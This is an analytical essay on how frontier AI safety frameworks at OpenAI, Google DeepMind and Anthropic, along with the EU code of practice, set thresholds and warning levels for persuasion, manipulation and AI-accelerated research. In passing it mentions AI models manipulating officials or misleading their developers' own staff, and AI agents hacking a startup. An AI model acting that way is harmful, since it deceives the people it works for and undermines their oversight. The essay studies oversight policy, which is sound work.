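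OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet its criteria for tracked risks. A tracked risk must be measurable, severe, and new, have a plausible route to severe harm, and do damage that is immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed. The last seems most likely, because people have time to notice and respond when opinions shift over several years. But that reasoning applies less well when an AI persuades a few officials before an irreversible vote.

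OpenAI added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It bans the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and it investigates influence operations. These measures mostly concern customers, so they would do little about a model that misled OpenAI's own staff.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "Research Category", its term for risks it studies without setting full thresholds. OpenAI put nuclear weapons in that category when it stopped tracking them. Persuasion still appears briefly in the category's entry on long-range autonomy, which mentions tricking people into helping with an attack.

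By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) announced a critical level for "harmful manipulation" in September 2025. In the current wording, a model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale". This threshold is closer to level 3 than to level 2, because a large effect in an experiment isn't enough to meet it.

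Google DeepMind calls its threshold for manipulation exploratory and warns that it may change substantially. It recommends only moderate security for models that reach it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. The April 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Framework introduced lower warning levels for some other risks but not for manipulation.

The company does test for manipulation with human participants. A study that Google DeepMind (2026) published in March measures both efficacy (whether manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model attempts it). Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign each person to an AI with explicit steering, an AI with non-explicit steering, or a baseline without AI. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and give participants a chance to act on them. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have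 published results for any later model, including Gemini 4. Even a clear result would be hard to compare with the critical level, which doesn't quantify a "substantial" change.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, gives developers of the most advanced models a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET explains that developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The Commission's definition of harmful manipulation covers attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers" as well as large populations.

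OpenAI began covering manipulation again in May 2026, partly to comply with this code. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers each for hacking, weapons (such as biological and chemical ones) and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes that category as exploratory and thinks it can handle it better by monitoring models after release than by testing them beforehand. This seems to conflict with the code's demand for measurable tiers, although the document is only a public summary and the full version may contain more. Monitoring after release also comes too late if a model has already spent months advising the company's own staff before release.

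The finding that AI persuades people better than experts do doesn't appear to have triggered any of these rules. OpenAI had no persuasion threshold when those experiments began in October 2025. Google DeepMind's threshold requires severe harm, whereas the experiments found a shift in opinion that had mostly faded months later. Under the EU code, a company could define "beats experts in text" as a tier its models have already passed and set the next tier higher.

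### Rules based on observation and on forecasts

A company can act when it sees a dangerous ability or when it expects one. The difference is clearest in the thresholds for AI research. In an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

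UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had warned only that this might happen soon in an earlier version of the filing. In that version, Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again. That is a good argument for letting a forecast trigger safety rules.

| Threshold for AI research | When a company meets it | Evidence needed |
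|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Observed effect |
| OpenAI, Critical, "lagging indicator" | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Observed effect |
| OpenAI, Critical, "leading indicator" | An AI agent is a superhuman research scientist | Observed ability |
| Anthropic, AI-accelerated progress | Progress has sharply accelerated, or the company expects it to | Observed effect or forecast |

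Waiting for an observed effect can allow a lot of progress before the safety rules apply. If AI makes OpenAI's research five times as fast as it was in 2024, and "several months" means three, the company will have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace by the time the lagging indicator applies. The leading indicator should apply sooner, since an agent has to be good at research before it can speed research up, but it still applies only after someone has built that agent.

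Whether a speedup triggers a safety rule also depends on the rule's wording. The doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic could reasonably count as a substantial acceleration under Google DeepMind's rule, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold standard.

A forecast gives a company more time but will sometimes be wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If being without safeguards when they are needed would be ten times as bad as the burden of preparing them, preparation is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing them is above 10%. A company could therefore be right to act on a forecast that it thinks is probably wrong.

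Forecasts are also easier to argue with. An executive who wants to continue can choose a slower trend, and nobody can prove him wrong until the ability arrives. A rule based on forecasts works better if the company names its data and method in advance.

The EU code also uses forecasts. Developers must act if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

### How early a warning must come

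A warning level has to leave enough time to prepare. If the measured quantity doubles every d months and safeguards take L months, then:

Warning level = dangerous level / 2^(L/d)

Suppose safeguards take six months to put in place and the quantity doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon has recently done. In six months the quantity doubles 1.67 times, which is 3.2-fold growth. The warning level must therefore be about a third of the dangerous level.

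In practice the threshold should be lower still, because companies test only at intervals and a test might underestimate the model. The table accounts for these problems one at a time, assuming for illustration that a time horizon of 167 hours, or one work month, would be dangerous.

| What the margin allows for | Warning level, as a share of the dangerous level | Warning level in hours |
|---|---|---|
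| Six months to prepare safeguards | 32% | 53 |
| The same, with tests three months apart | 18% | 30 |
| The same, with a horizon up to 2.3 times the estimate | 8% | 13 |

The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, which is about halfway to the first warning level, nearly at the second and well past the third. A company that allowed for every problem in the table would already be preparing.

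The calculation also depends on the forecast growth rate. If a company expected a doubling every seven months, it would set the warning at 55% of the dangerous level. If the real doubling time were 3.6 months, the company would have about three months' notice, and the safeguards would be three months late. Google DeepMind allows for this by saying it may test more often or move its alert thresholds if progress speeds up.

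### Why persuasion has no warning level yet

The formula needs a dangerous level, a growth rate and a preparation time, and nobody knows any of them for persuasion.

Suppose an average shift of 30 points would be dangerous. If AI's persuasive effect doubled every 3.6 months, a warning level meant to give six months' notice would be about 9.5 points. AI moved people by 12.9 points in the debater experiments, so the warning should already have been triggered. But if the effect grew by a steady 3 points a year, it would rise only 1.5 points in six months, and the warning level would be 28.5 points, more than twice AI's measured effect. Researchers haven't repeated the same test often enough to tell which growth rate is right.

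The 30-point figure is also arbitrary. An AI that can shift opinions that far may do little harm through text messages that most voters ignore, but a great deal as an adviser to ministers. A definition of a dangerous level would have to include who talks to the AI and for how long, as well as how far it shifts their opinions.

Preparation time is just as uncertain. A company might build better monitoring in six months. But Google DeepMind is also relying on society's defences, and people may need years to learn when to distrust an AI. If they need three years and the dangerous quantity doubles every 3.6 months, it will double ten times in that period, so the warning level would have to be about a thousandth of the dangerous one. For a 30-point threshold, that is 0.03 points, far too small to detect in any realistic experiment.

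For each risk with tiers, the EU code says a developer must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. METR (2025) includes a section for these estimates in a template that companies can adapt. For persuasion, an honest range would probably cover many years, but publishing it would still show outsiders what the company was assuming.

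### How a persuasion rule could slow a takeoff

A persuasion threshold could slow AI research, even though persuasion contributes little to that research, because companies usually use the same general-purpose model for both. If a company stops training a model because it is too persuasive, the model also stops getting better at research.

The closest precedent is in hacking. OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026 because tests suggested that they might have reached the framework's Critical level (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold later that month. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that people couldn't continue their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules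 after AI agents hacked startup*). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed that the company's safety requirements were slowing releases and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI acted here without establishing that Astra had crossed the threshold. If companies treated persuasion the same way, a worrying but inconclusive test could delay a model by weeks or months. The delay would matter most if the paused model was the company's best model for research and no other model could take over its work.

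Google DeepMind's current rule would probably not have this effect. For misuse risks, which include manipulation, the rule requires deployment safeguards only before external release, and explicitly not for internal use or further development. A model that reached the manipulation level could keep doing research inside the company while its public release was delayed, so the rule would protect the public but barely slow a takeoff.

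### Late tests and changing rules

A test can come too late even if the threshold is well chosen. Google DeepMind promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, but employees may have used the model for months by then. Tests with human participants can add months to the delay.

Testing the wrong version of a model causes a similar problem. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This matters for persuasion because extra training can make a model several points more persuasive without making it larger. A company could test a model, find it safe, and miss what a customer later trained it to do.

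Companies can also change the rule. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old policy tied capability levels to required safeguards and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was therefore no longer committed to pausing when it met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress nine months later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi reads the company's October filing as showing that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

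A revision can also make a policy stricter. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, as its models approached or crossed the existing thresholds, and promised tougher safeguards, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But a company has a conflict of interest when it rewrites its rules just as they start to cost it money, even if the new rules are stricter.

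Some policies can become less strict without being revised, because they let a company consider what its rivals have released. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously, announce the change, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind likewise reasons that a release adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already available.

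This reasoning is a particular problem for persuasion, since models that beat experts are already public. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, each one point more persuasive than the last. After 20 releases, AI is 20 points more persuasive, yet each company could argue that its own latest model had added almost nothing. A threshold that didn't move with the competition would prevent this.

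The EU code makes it harder for a company to drop a risk quietly. Developers who sign it can't remove manipulation from the four specified risks, and they must record every change to their frameworks and send the updated version to the EU's AI Office. Developers still write their own tiers, so the office needs people who can tell whether a tier is too high or a forecast too slow. When the European Commission published the code's safety chapter, the experts who led its drafting warned that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier, and they recommended a dedicated foresight unit.
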